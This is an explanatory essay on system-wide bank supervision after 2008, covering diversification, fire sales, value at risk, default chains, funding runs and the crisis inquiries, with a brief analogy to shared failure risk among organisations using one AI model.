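# System-wide supervision of banks after 2008 and what it suggests for risks shared by users of one AI model

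## Supervising one bank and supervising the banking system

Macroprudential supervision aims to limit distress in the financial system as a whole, while microprudential supervision, the older practice, aims to keep each financial firm sound. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, public authorities mostly examined banks one at a time. Many banks then got into trouble together, and governments have since set up bodies to watch the whole system. A similar problem may now be forming outside finance, where many organisations rely on a few AI models and may have no way to know how one fault would affect them all at once.

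### A bank's balance sheet

A balance sheet has two sides. On one are the assets, the things the bank owns: mostly loans, plus securities (tradable claims such as bonds) and some cash. On the other is the funding, which is where the money came from. Customers supply deposits and can usually withdraw them on demand. Other banks and investors lend for days or months, and the bank counts on them to renew. The remainder is capital, the part of the funding that belongs to the bank's owners and absorbs losses first. The two sides always come to the same total, as in this invented example:

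| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 80 | Deposits | 60 |
| Securities | 15 | Short-term borrowing | 35 |
| Cash | 5 | Capital | 5 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Capital is a form of funding and not an asset, so Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in the Bank of England primer *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn against the common description of it as money that a bank sets aside. The 5 of capital in the table has gone into loans and securities like the rest of the bank's money. It protects the bank because the bank does not have to pay it back. If borrowers default on loans worth 3, assets fall to 97, the bank still owes 95 to depositors and lenders, and the owners' share drops from 5 to 2. A loss of more than 5 leaves the bank with debts greater than its assets.

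Leverage is assets divided by capital, here 100 / 5 = 20. A 5% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the owners' capital. Losses also push leverage up. After a loss of 1, assets are 99, capital is 4 and leverage is almost 25. If the bank wants to return to 20 without asking its shareholders for money, it has to shrink its assets to 80, so a loss of 1 leads it to sell 19 of assets and use the proceeds to pay off debt.

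A bank can also fail without any bad loans. Suppose its short-term lenders hear a rumour and decline to renew their lending, so the bank must find 35. It has 5 in cash and can sell its securities for 15. It must raise the other 15 by selling long-term loans, which few people will buy in a hurry. If buyers pay only 70% of what the loans are worth, the bank must sell about 21 of loans to raise 15, and the loss of about 6 is more than its capital. Liquidity is the ability to pay debts as they fall due, and solvency is the ability to cover them in full. In this example, a shortage of liquidity made the bank insolvent.

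A bank supervisor is a public authority, in some countries part of the central bank, that licenses banks, inspects their accounts and controls, enforces minimum standards, and can order a weak bank to raise capital or close. Its aim, according to Farag and colleagues, is for each bank to have enough capital and liquidity for the risks it takes.

### Two kinds of supervision

That aim can be read narrowly or widely. Crockett (2000), then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that serves central banks, explained the difference to an audience of supervisors in his speech *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*. He defined the microprudential objective as limiting the likelihood that individual institutions fail, which he thought made most sense as a way to protect depositors. The macroprudential objective is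 to limit the cost of financial distress to the economy. He compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities in which each security is a bank. A microprudential supervisor gives equal and separate attention to every security, while a macroprudential supervisor is concerned with how the whole portfolio performs.

In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, Borio (2003) set out the contrast systematically. Microprudential supervision works from the bottom up. The supervisor sets requirements according to each bank's own risk, and the risk of the system is whatever results. Macroprudential supervision works from the top down. The supervisor first decides how large a loss the system can bear, then sets each bank's requirements according to how much it adds to the system's risk. Correlation between banks is therefore central to the top-down method,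 while the bottom-up method ignores it. Suppose ten banks each have a one in a hundred chance of failing in a given year (the numbers are again invented). If their failures are independent, two or more banks will fail in the same year about once in 230 years. If all ten hold the same loans, all ten will fail together once in a hundred years. A supervisor who assesses each bank separately would record the same ten probabilities in both cases.

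Supervisors often compare a bank with its peers, but this method has the same weakness. Crockett pointed out that it assumes the average is correct. The comparison therefore can't reveal a mistake that every bank has made.

The two views also differ on where risk comes from. The microprudential view treats a recession or a fall in house prices as an outside event that a bank can only prepare for, while the macroprudential view holds that banks partly cause such events. Crockett's example was lending in a recession. It is sensible for any one bank to tighten its standards, but if all of them do, businesses lose credit, the recession deepens, and the loans already on the banks' books get worse. He therefore objected to the maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". The maxim is stricter than it needs to be, because an economy can withstand the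 occasional bank failure, and a supervisor who tries to prevent every one ends up sheltering bad banks. It also fails to ensure stability, because the steps that make each bank look sounder can weaken the others.

Both men said they were describing extremes. Supervisors in 2000 already used some of each approach. They paid more attention to large banks, for instance, and watched for concentrations of lending across the industry, so the disagreement was about how to balance the two.

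### The word "macroprudential" before the crisis

None of this was new in 2000. Clement (2010), in *The term “macroprudential”*, traced the word through the BIS archives to a meeting of the Cooke Committee on 28 and 29 June 1979. The committee, the forerunner of today's Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, brought together banking supervisors from the large economies and was named after its chairman, W. P. Cooke of the Bank of England. Banks were lending heavily to developing countries, and the members were discussing whether to collect data on how far banks funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing. Cooke said the committee should deal with the problems of individual banks and not those of the economy, but that it could justifiably concern itself with the problems in between, which he called macro-prudential.

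A Bank of England paper of October 1979 described risks that a supervisor looking at banks one at a time could miss. Each bank's lending might be growing at a sustainable pace even though total lending was not. Banks might judge a loan to a government by how earlier loans had performed and overlook the wider risk of lending to governments. They also worried about interest rates but underrated the danger that their own funding would dry up. The crisis began in 2007 with that kind of loss of funding.

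A working party under Alexandre Lamfalussy, the BIS's economic adviser, drew on the paper for its February 1980 report to central bank governors, which contained the word "macro-prudential" seven times in 14 pages. A first draft of the governors' public statement also called on supervisors to take the macro-prudential view into account. The governors left this out of the final text because, Clement found, some thought it might suggest that supervisors had been doing their work badly. The Cooke Committee was also reluctant to use its tools for such a purpose. The word first appeared in public in 1986, in a BIS report on financial innovation, and was then seldom seen until the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

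Borio also argued that the expensive crises came mainly from common exposures, in which many banks depended on the same thing, typically property prices and a long credit boom, and one shock hit them together. His examples included Japan's crisis, those of the Nordic countries around 1990 and East Asia's later in that decade. Much of the literature on systemic risk, the risk that a whole system stops working, dealt instead with contagion, the spread of failure from one firm to another through debts, funding or loss of confidence. Borio granted that contagion happens and named the German bank Herstatt, which failed in 1974, and Barings as possible cases. His evidence for common exposures was a pattern across episodes, with charts of credit and asset prices for four countries, and he conceded that economists understood the process poorly. He also noted that the usual indicators of risk tend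 to be at their lowest near the top of the boom, which makes the risk hard to measure.

The institution that hosted the world's bank supervisors had therefore published the diagnosis, but supervisors had few powers to act on it. Crockett suspected that supervision was still mostly microprudential in practice. As evidence, he noted that banks with the same risks faced the same minimum capital standards, whether or not their failure would hurt the whole economy. Laws often required supervisors to protect depositors, and their tools worked on single institutions, so they tended to set their goals at that level too.

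His successor returned to the subject in October 2006, ten months before the crisis broke, in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* (Knight, 2006). Knight reported some real measures. The Bank of Spain had made banks base their provisions for bad loans on experience over both good and bad years, so that provisions would not shrink away in a boom, and several authorities in Asia and Europe had tightened limits on mortgage lending or raised capital requirements as credit grew. He thought awareness had advanced the most and the use of tools the least. Authorities with different aims controlled the tools (tax officials and accounting standard-setters disliked provisions for losses that had not yet happened), and tightening in good times was unpopular. It was also impossible to say with confidence when to tighten. Knight asked whether an apparent imbalance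 that did not correct itself was no imbalance after all or a growing danger.

According to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2009), no regulator in the United States saw protecting the whole system as its job. Bini Smaghi, a member of the European Central Bank's (ECB) executive board, said in his speech *Going Forward* (2009) that the ECB, the BIS, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were among those that had publicly warned of many of the risks. He was crediting his own institution, which is a reason for some caution, but he also said that the warnings had not changed how markets or supervisors behaved, and that nobody had understood how violently the separate risks would combine.

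### The crisis of 2007 to 2009

The trouble started with American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. Lenders had made large numbers of these loans, and financial firms had bundled them into securities for investors around the world. Many holders of these supposedly safe securities paid for them with short-term borrowing, often through separate companies that did not appear on a bank's own balance sheet. In effect, they had the balance sheet in the table above, but with a larger share of the funding that can disappear. New Century, the largest American subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Financial Crisis* records that in July the investment bank Bear Stearns announced that two of its hedge funds had lost nearly all their investors' capital.

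On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because, The Independent later recounted, it could not value the American mortgage debt in them. The same day the trouble reached the market where banks lend to each other. The BIS's *The global financial crisis*, a chapter of its 2009 annual report, describes companies that had financed mortgage securities with commercial paper (short-term debt sold to investors) and could no longer sell new paper when the old fell due. The European Central Bank put €95 billion into the market, according to the IMF's *Timeline of Relevant Events*.

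Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that relied heavily on market funding, was an early casualty. The Bank of England gave it emergency support on 14 September 2007, and depositors queued to withdraw their money. McGraw Hill's *Time line of the financial crisis* dates the government's guarantee of existing deposits to three days later. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008. In March, Bear Stearns ran out of liquidity, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the American authorities.

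By the end of August 2008, financial firms around the world had written off about $500 billion, and investors' concern had shifted from whether banks could fund themselves to whether they were solvent. For example, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the American mortgage market, announced that they had adequate capital, but the government took control of both on 7 September.

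The crisis was already severe when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and it then spread across the financial system. The next day Reserve Primary, a large money market fund (a fund that savers treat much like a bank account), could no longer value its shares at a full dollar, and investors withdrew large sums. The government stepped in to support the insurance company AIG the same day. The BIS notes that the authorities had to enlarge and restructure that rescue repeatedly over the following months.

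Public rescues followed. At the end of September Britain nationalised Bradford & Bingley, three European governments put capital into the banking and insurance group Fortis, and Ireland guaranteed the debts of six banks. The American House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion plan to buy troubled assets on 29 September, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. On 13 October euro area governments promised to recapitalise their banks, and reports emerged that the US Treasury would invest $125 billion in nine large banks. Britain increased its stake in Royal Bank of Scotland in January 2009. The BIS dates the first signs of market optimism to mid-March.

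### Banks in 2007 and users of one AI model

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company, the provider, trains once on broad data and makes available for use in many different products. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a hospital that has it summarise patients' notes or a lender that has it read loan applications. A deployer can test the model on its own cases and find the error rate tolerable, but it will often not know how many others depend on the same model, or whether they would all meet the same error on the same day. Similarly, a bank in early 2007 could examine its own mortgage securities but had no good way to learn how many other banks held similar ones and funded them in the same way. The similarity is easy to overstate, because banks hurt one another through prices and debts, and it is not obvious what would carry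 harm from one hospital to another apart from the model itself. Researchers have only begun to measure how often systems built on shared models fail on the same cases. But if the comparison holds, careful testing by each deployer will not be enough, and the provider or a public supervisor will need an overview that no single deployer has.

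## How banks that each look safe can fail together

### Diversification

A bank that spreads its money over many assets can survive a heavy loss on any one of them, so bankers and supervisors usually favour diversification. But two banks that both spread their money over everything end up holding the same assets. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, argued that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes a crisis in which banks fail together more likely.

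In an invented example, two assets have independent losses. Per 100 invested, each asset has a 90% chance of losing nothing, a 9% chance of losing 15, and a 1% chance of losing 40. Two banks each have 100 to invest and capital of 12, so a loss of 15 is enough to make either fail. If each bank puts everything into a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 10% × 10% = 1%.

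Now let each bank put half its money into each asset. The two banks then always make the same loss:

| Losses on the two assets | Probability | Loss at each bank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 81% | 0 | Both survive |
| 0 and 15 | 16.2% | 7.5 | Both survive |
| 15 and 15 | 0.81% | 15 | Both fail |
| 0 and 40 | 1.8% | 20 | Both fail |
| 15 and 40 | 0.18% | 27.5 | Both fail |
| 40 and 40 | 0.01% | 40 | Both fail |

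Each bank now fails 2.8% of the time instead of 10%, but whenever one fails, the other does too. A loss of 15 on one asset used to make the bank that held it fail, but the two banks can now absorb it between them. A loss of 40 on one asset used to make only one bank fail, and now it makes both fail.

Mixing removes an 18% chance that exactly one bank fails, but adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance that both do. The banks should therefore mix unless a double failure is more than ten times as harmful as a single one. It could be that harmful, because a healthy competitor can buy a failed bank's loans and take on its customers, which isn't possible when both banks fail.

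Wagner's model has the same structure, but asset values vary continuously. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park restated it with formulas in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (2020). Each asset's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and a bank fails if its portfolio is worth less than a threshold. Let q be the chance that a bank with a single asset fails. If each bank holds a different asset, both fail with probability q². If each holds half of both assets, each fails with probability 2q², and since their portfolios are identical, they fail together. For q = 10%, diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure from 10% to 2% but doubles the risk of joint failure from 1% to 2%.

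If each bank puts only a quarter of its money into the other's asset, the formulas give a fall in its own chance of failure to about 2.7% and a rise in the chance of joint failure to only 1.3%. Going from a quarter to a half lowers the first number by another 0.7 points and raises the second by the same amount. The early steps of diversification therefore add little joint risk for the individual risk they remove, while the last steps add much more. This helps explain why Wagner concluded that full diversification is undesirable once a systemic crisis has costs beyond those of the individual failures. If those extra costs are large enough, he found, the best amount of mixing can be arbitrarily low.

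Cadenas and colleagues accepted the mathematics but disputed what a regulator should conclude from it. They said banks and regulators judge risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is expected not to exceed over a set period at a set probability. Diversification usually lowers VaR. In the example with the table, it reduces a bank's 95% VaR from 15 to 7.5. They also showed that if both banks mix to the same degree, their combined position is no more likely to end in a loss than before they mixed.

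The answer does depend on the measure, but adding the two banks' positions together treats them as one bank, so that a surplus at one covers a shortfall at the other. Mixing the positions changes who bears the loss but leaves the combined loss the same, so a measure of the combined loss doesn't show whether one bank has failed or both.

Banks also have reasons to become more alike than is good for the system. Wagner (2009), in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation*, pointed out that a failing bank does more damage to other banks, for instance by raising their cost of borrowing, when those banks are close to failure themselves. A bank has no reason to count that damage when it chooses its assets. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) listed further incentives. Governments are likely to rescue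 banks that fail together, so a bank is safer failing with others than alone. Managers who do badly alongside their peers tend to keep their jobs. Banks also insure one another too heavily, because this protects each of them against its own bad luck, even though it makes joint failures more likely.

### Forced selling

So far the losses have come from outside the banks. Banks can also cause them by selling. The bank in the previous section, with its leverage target of 20, had to sell 19 of assets after a loss of 1. Suppose that the loss came from a 1% fall in prices, that the selling pushes prices down by another 1%, and that the same thing happens again after the next sale:

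| | Assets | Debt | Capital | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 95 | 5 | |
| Price falls 1% | 99 | 95 | 4 | 19 |
| After the sale | 80 | 76 | 4 | |
| Price falls another 1% | 79.2 | 76 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| After the sale | 64 | 60.8 | 3.2 | |
| Price falls another 1% | 63.4 | 60.8 | 2.6 | 12.2 |
| After the sale | 51.2 | 48.6 | 2.6 | |

Prices have fallen by about 3% in total, and the bank has sold almost half of its assets and lost almost half of its capital. Economists call this a fire sale, meaning forced selling that pushes down an asset's price and so causes losses for everyone else who holds it.

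To keep its leverage constant after a loss, a bank must sell assets equal to the loss multiplied by its ratio of debt to capital. A bank with capital of 5 and debt of 95 has a ratio of 19, so a loss of 1 forces it to sell 19. A bank with capital of 10 and debt of 90 would have to sell only 9.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each sale moves the price by 1%. If the first sale had moved the price by only 0.1%, the second would have been about 1.5 and the process would have died out. A small bank that sells alone can expect something like this. If a hundred similar banks sell the same assets in the same week, each may face the situation in the table, and none can tell from its own accounts which case it is in.

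Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *Vulnerable Banks*, turned this into a general model for any number of banks and assets. It takes as given what each bank holds, how much leverage it wants, and how far a sale of a certain size lowers each price. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. One or more asset prices fall, and each bank's loss is the sum of its holdings multiplied by the price falls.
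2. Each bank sells assets equal to its loss multiplied by its ratio of debt to capital. It sells a slice of everything it owns, in proportion to its holdings.
3. For each asset, the sales of all the banks add up to a total, and the price falls by that total multiplied by the asset's price impact.
4. Every bank that holds the asset takes a second loss, whether or not the first price fall affected it.

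The total of the second losses, divided by the banks' combined capital, measures how vulnerable the system is to sales by its own banks. The same calculation shows how much one bank's selling costs the others, and how much a bank would lose if the others sold.

Forced sales can spread a loss to a bank that never owned the asset that first fell in price. Suppose three banks each have assets of 100 and capital of 5, and sell assets after a loss to bring them back to 20 times capital. One holds only mortgage securities, another only corporate bonds, and the third half of each. Mortgage securities fall by 1%. The mortgage bank loses 1 and sells 19 of them. The mixed bank loses 0.5 and must sell 9.5, split equally between its two assets, so it sells 4.75 of corporate bonds. If each unit sold lowers the price of that asset by 0.04%, mortgage securities fall by another 0.95% and corporate bonds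 by 0.19%. The corporate bond bank therefore loses 0.19, though it owned no mortgage securities and may never have dealt with the mixed bank. The first price fall cost the three banks 1.5 in total, and the selling costs them another 1.71, which is about 11% of their original capital.

Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to European banks that held risky government debt in 2010 and 2011, and to American financial institutions between 2001 and 2010. Within the model, measures to keep individual banks solvent always did less good than measures to reduce the spillovers between them. The result supports the macroprudential view, but the model is mechanical. Its banks don't wait, raise capital from shareholders or choose to sell the asset that will lose them least. The size of every loss also depends on an estimate of price impact, which is hardest to make for the market panics in which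 it matters.

Fire sales do happen, though, and not only among banks. Goodhart and Wagner gave an example from the summer of 2007, when several hedge funds followed the same computer-driven strategies and held similar portfolios. When one fund sold its holdings, the prices of those assets fell, and other funds that held them had to sell too.

### Risk measures that every firm follows

Leverage targets make firms sell together. Limits based on value at risk (VaR) do too, and they are worse because VaR itself changes with the market. Regulators accepted VaR in the mid-1990s as a basis for the capital that banks must hold against trading losses, as Cadenas and colleagues note, and it became the most widely used measure of its kind.

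Suppose a trading firm limits its daily VaR to 4 at a probability of 99%. In recent price data, its asset lost no more than 2% on 99 days out of 100, so the firm may hold 200. Then the market grows calmer, the 2% figure drops to 1%, and the same limit allows the firm to hold 400. Its reported risk is still 4, so by its own standards it is as careful as before.

One day the price falls by 1.5%, leaving the firm's holding worth 394. When the firm updates its estimate, it returns to 2%. The firm is again allowed to hold only 200, so it has to sell 194. A firm that did this alone might find buyers easily. But other firms estimate VaR from the same public prices with similar methods, so they will have built up their holdings in the same months and will reach their limits on the same day. The firms that would normally buy after a fall in price are trying to sell. The price falls much further, the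 estimates rise again, and the limits require more sales.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin introduced the term endogenous risk in 2002 for risk that people in a market create by reacting to one another, as opposed to risk from outside the market, such as an earthquake. VaR treats all risk as if it came from outside. That is sensible for something like the weather, which doesn't depend on what forecasters do. The recent prices in the example may have described the calm period accurately, but they came from days when few firms were near their limits, so they contained no information about a day when all of them would have to sell. A longer price history might include an earlier crisis, but this would help only in part, because the losses in that crisis reflected the holdings and limits that firms had at the time.

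The error is also systematic. Measured risk is lowest near the top of a boom, as Borio had noted, when firms that follow it hold their largest positions. In *Macro-Prudential Regulation*, Persaud (2009) repeated his line from 2000 that "the observation of safety creates risk and the observation of risk creates safety". He thought VaR was only part of the problem. Accounting rules that value assets at current market prices, credit models that use market interest rates, and credit ratings all gave firms signals that moved together, and regulators had encouraged or required several of these practices in the name of prudence.

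Goodhart and Wagner added that supervisors increase the risk of banks failing together by spreading "best practice". If every bank adopts the best available method of managing risk, every bank will respond to a shock in the same way. They argued that a stable system needs competing views of risk. That advice is hard to follow because a supervisor who wants variety has to let some banks use methods that look inferior when each bank is examined separately.

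Persaud found in the capital rules the same mistake that Crockett had objected to, and called it a fallacy of composition, which means inferring that something is true of a whole because it is true of each part. A bank that sells an asset when it becomes risky is being prudent, but if many do so, the price collapses and banks that would have been safe must sell too. This can happen even if no bank is reckless or badly informed about its own position. Making individual banks safer still helps. In the fire-sale arithmetic above, a bank with more capital per unit of debt sells less after the same loss, which benefits other banks. But every bank meeting its own standard doesn't guarantee that the system can take a shock, because the standard assumes that prices won't depend on what the banks do next.

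Persaud also concluded that the same asset can be riskier for one institution than for another. A loan that can't be sold quickly is dangerous for a bank that must repay its own lenders next month, but much less so for an institution that can hold it for years. He suggested that Northern Rock might have survived with the same assets if it had borrowed for longer periods.

### Chains of default

Banks also lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause another's directly. Working out the damage is awkward because the debts often run in circles. What bank A can pay depends on what it receives from C, which depends on what C receives from B, which depends on A. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to solve for all the payments at once, using the ordinary principles of bankruptcy law. A bank never pays more than it has. Its owners get nothing until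 it has paid its debts in full. And if it can't pay in full, its creditors share what there is in proportion to what it owes them. In short:

**what a bank pays = the smaller of (what it owes) and (its outside assets + what other banks actually pay it)**

Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one set of payments always satisfies this rule for every bank at once, and that under mild conditions there is only one. The conditions exclude cases such as two banks that owe each other 1 and have no other assets, where the rule is satisfied whether both pay 1 or neither pays anything.

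Here is an invented system of three banks. "Outside assets" are loans to households and businesses, and depositors rank equally with other creditors:

| Bank | Outside assets | Other banks owe it | It owes | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 5 (from C) | 12 to B, 8 to C | 2 |
| B | 4 | 12 (from A) | 14 to C | 2 |
| C | 5 | 8 (from A), 14 (from B) | 5 to A, 20 to depositors | 2 |

Bank A's borrowers default, and its outside assets drop by 7, to 10. If we first assume that everyone else pays in full, A has 10 + 5 = 15 and owes 20, so it fails. It pays three fifths of the 15, which is 9, to B and the other 6 to C. B now has 4 + 9 = 13 and owes 14, so it fails too. C has 5 of its own, 6 from A and 13 from B, which makes 24, but it owes 25, so it also fails. C therefore can't pay A the full 5, which slightly reduces what A can pay. Once this shortfall is carried through all three banks,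 A pays 14.75 of its 20, B pays 12.85 of its 14, and C pays 23.75 of its 25.

C might have seen the risk in its loan to A, but more than a third of its loss came through B, which had made no bad loans to the public. To foresee that loss, C would have had to know how much B had lent to A and how little capital B had.

Eisenberg and Noe's procedure for finding the payments follows the same steps, adding failed banks in rounds until no new ones appear. The rounds separate banks that were weak on their own account, which fail in the first round, from those brought down by others, which fail later. A bank's troubles can spread only within what Eisenberg and Noe called its risk orbit, which is all the banks that can be reached from it by following debts from debtor to creditor, however long the path.

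Whoever does the calculation needs the whole table of debts, which is why Eisenberg and Noe's paper attracted interest after the crisis. *Meeting with Bloomberg LP* (Bleicher, 2010), a memorandum for the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, records a discussion with the data company Bloomberg about the information needed to measure systemic risk. Bloomberg sent a 1999 draft of Eisenberg and Noe's paper afterwards.

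People may overrate default chains because they are easy to picture. In Eisenberg and Noe's model, defaults move a loss around without adding to it. In the example, A lost 7 and the total loss was also 7, of which the three banks' capital absorbed 6 and C's depositors 1. In the earlier fire-sale example, a first loss of 1.5 led to a further 1.71. (Whoever bought the assets cheaply may gain later, but the banks that sold don't get the money back.) Actual default chains are worse than the model's because real bankruptcies destroy value through legal costs and delay. Even so, a chain has to use up each bank's capital before it can pass to the next, while a fall in the price of a common asset reaches every holder at once.

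Simulations mostly suggest that chains of default become serious when something else has already weakened the banks. *A dynamic approach merging network theory and credit risk techniques*, which used data on large European banks, identified a state of "strong contagion" in which the first losses make further failures much more likely. This state appears when banks have too little capital or markets are extremely volatile. Bluhm and Krahnen (2011), in *Default Risk in an Interconnected Banking System with Endogeneous Asset Markets*, modelled both debts between banks and asset prices that respond to sales. In their model, whether a shock led to multiple failures depended on how strong the banks' balance sheets were and how easily they could sell their assets.

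The two channels also reinforce each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage each one causes. *Bank Diversity and Financial Contagion* (Caiazzo and Zazzaro, 2023) models banks that owe each other money and hold assets in common. It finds that common assets make the system more vulnerable even to a shock that starts at a single bank. When the price of those assets falls, all the banks holding them have less capital to absorb another bank's default. Much of the research has studied one channel at a time, and *Dynamic Banking Systemic Risk Accumulation under Multiple-Risk Exposures* criticises work on banks in particular for this. Researchers also often know only how much each bank has lent to all other banks in total, and have to guess who lent to whom.

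The simulations are consistent with Borio's reading of past crises, in which common exposures caused most of the damage, but they don't prove it. They show that default chains matter under certain conditions, and several of those conditions held in 2008.

### Funding runs

In a run, damage spreads through lenders' expectations about each other. The bank in the previous section became insolvent when all its short-term lenders left. It can repay the first 20 of the 35 units it owes them without loss, but each further unit it repays costs it about 0.43 of capital, so it fails once lenders have withdrawn roughly 32. A lender should therefore renew if it expects the others to renew, and try to leave before them if it expects them to leave. Either expectation can prove correct, even though the bank's loans are equally good in both cases.

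This makes runs hard to foresee. According to *A Review of Micro-Based Systemic Risk Research from Multiple Perspectives*, the theory of self-fulfilling runs can explain some past runs but is difficult to use for prediction. It also means that a bank's safety depends partly on where other banks borrow. Goodhart and Wagner warned that if banks all raise money from similar sources, such as short-term wholesale markets, a disruption there will hit them all together, even if their loans are quite different. A bank that has to sell assets to repay its lenders also sets off the fire-sale process.

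### What a bank could compute from its own books

For each of these mechanisms, a careful bank before 2007 could have worked out part of the answer. The rest depended on other firms:

| | From its own books | Not from its own books |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Its own chance of failure, given estimates of the losses on its assets | The chance that it fails together with others, which depends on their holdings and capital |
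| Forced selling | How much it must sell after a given price fall | How many others must sell the same assets, and how far the price would then fall |
| Value at risk | The VaR of its positions, based on past prices | The losses it would face if other firms reached their limits on the same day |
| Default chains | How much it has lent to each bank | How much each of those banks could pay, which depends on debts further along the chain |
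| Funding runs | Its cash, and how much of its borrowing falls due each week | Whether its lenders will renew, and how many other banks rely on them |

Market prices were a poor guide to which banks would do well in the crisis. Persaud observed that investors had earlier paid more per unit of earnings for shares in Northern Rock, Bear Stearns, Fortis and Lehman Brothers than for shares in HSBC and JPMorgan, which came through the crisis better.

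Some of the entries on the right were recorded on other banks' books. A supervisor could have collected these by asking each bank it was allowed to question for its holdings, its leverage and its loans to other banks. Other entries, such as how far a price would fall when everyone sold and whether lenders would lose confidence, depended on decisions that people had not yet made, so even a supervisor with complete data would have had to estimate them.

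## What official inquiries said supervisors had missed

Between 2009 and 2011, several official inquiries asked why supervisors had not collected more of this information or acted on what they already had. They gave four main explanations: nobody held the data, the accepted models and theories ruled the danger out, no single agency was responsible, and people gave warnings that nobody had to act on. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. More data would not have helped supervisors who believed that markets corrected themselves, nor would a better model have helped if they had no duty to respond.

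### The inquiries and their evidence

In October 2008 the president of the European Commission asked Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the IMF, and seven other experts to advise on financial supervision. The de Larosière Group held hearings, read written submissions from interested parties, and reported in February 2009. In Britain the finance minister gave a similar task to Adair Turner, the new chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised the country's banks, so Turner was partly judging his own agency. *The Turner Review* (2009) appeared a month after the de Larosière report and relied more on market data and economic theory.

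The United States set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a bipartisan panel of ten. The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of public hearings, according to the Federal Depository Library Program's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*. Its January 2011 report included 126 pages of dissent.

Lamdany and Wagner (2011), in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, examined what the IMF told its member countries between 2004 and 2007. (Nancy Wagner is not the Wagner who modelled diversification.) They led a team at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which operates independently of IMF management. The IMF doesn't supervise banks, but part of its job is to warn governments about risks to their economies. The team read confidential papers and interviewed IMF staff, so it had unusually direct evidence of what officials thought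 before the crisis.

### Missing data

The de Larosière Group found that supervisors often lacked information about how much leverage had built up worldwide. Some received it too late, and some had not insisted on getting it. They also knew little about who would bear the losses on mortgage securities. Banks had sold these securities to spread the risk, but nobody could check whether it had spread or had collected somewhere less visible.

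Much of the risk had built up in the banks. The FSA found that most of the losses fell on highly leveraged banks and similar firms rather than on investors who meant to hold the securities for years. A bank would sell loans that another bank's trading desk then bought, or it would sell them but keep part of the risk through a derivative, a contract whose value depends on another asset. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, American officials thought risk had been diversified when it had been concentrated. A month before Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created.

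Some of the missing figures would have been very hard to produce. Measuring how far a whole financial system funds long-term loans with short-term borrowing would require merging every firm's balance sheet and canceling out the debts between them, a task the FSA called impossibly difficult.

Lamdany and Wagner nevertheless concluded that a lack of data was not a core reason for the IMF's failure. Its staff had ignored or misread the figures they did have on credit growth, leverage and household debt. In April 2008, without any extra data, the IMF estimated that financial firms' losses could reach $1 trillion. Senior officials in some advanced economies called the estimate alarmist. IMF economists had also warned about several emerging economies for which they had less information, and had praised the financial systems of rich countries despite gaps in the data.

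This is good evidence about the IMF, but it applies only partly to bank supervisors. National totals can show that credit is growing dangerously fast, but not which banks hold the same securities. By April 2008 the prices of mortgage securities had already fallen a long way, so the losses were easier to estimate than they would have been two years earlier. In 2009 IMF staff tried new warning indicators on data available in 2006, and the indicators put the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland at high risk of a financial crisis. But the staff had designed them after the crisis, as Lamdany and Wagner acknowledged, when it was much easier to know what to look for.

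### Models and market theory

According to the FSA, regulators in many countries had assumed that markets are efficient and rational. They believed that market prices were a good guide to value, that mathematics could measure trading risk, that investors would restrain reckless banks, and that competition would eliminate useless financial products. If so, a supervisor could add little to the judgement of a bank's own managers. FSA staff had therefore concentrated on whether a bank had the right reporting lines and procedures, and seldom challenged its business strategy.

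Risk models also reassured supervisors. From about 2003, leverage rose sharply at many large banks, but measures based on value at risk showed no such rise, and supervisors used those measures to set capital requirements for trading. At one bank that the FSA used as an example, trading assets made up 57% of total assets in 2007 but accounted for only 4% of the capital requirement. Turner thought the models' sophistication had itself done harm, because it led people to believe they could ignore plain warning signs such as rapid growth in lending.

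He left open how much of this was fixable. Banks could estimate risk from ten years of prices instead of one, and stop assuming that extreme losses are as rare as a bell curve implies. But the models would still leave out firms' effects on one another and rest on the assumption that the future follows the same distribution as the past. If economic events don't follow stable probabilities at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the risk can't be estimated from past prices, however many years they cover.

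Market prices gave no better warning. Before the crash, the cost of insuring large banks' debt against default suggested that risk in the sector was at a historic low. The same prices ranked the banks moderately well and, unlike the share prices Persaud examined, showed Northern Rock as riskier than others. Crockett had pointed out this weakness of peer comparison, which can rank banks against each other but miss risk across the whole sector.

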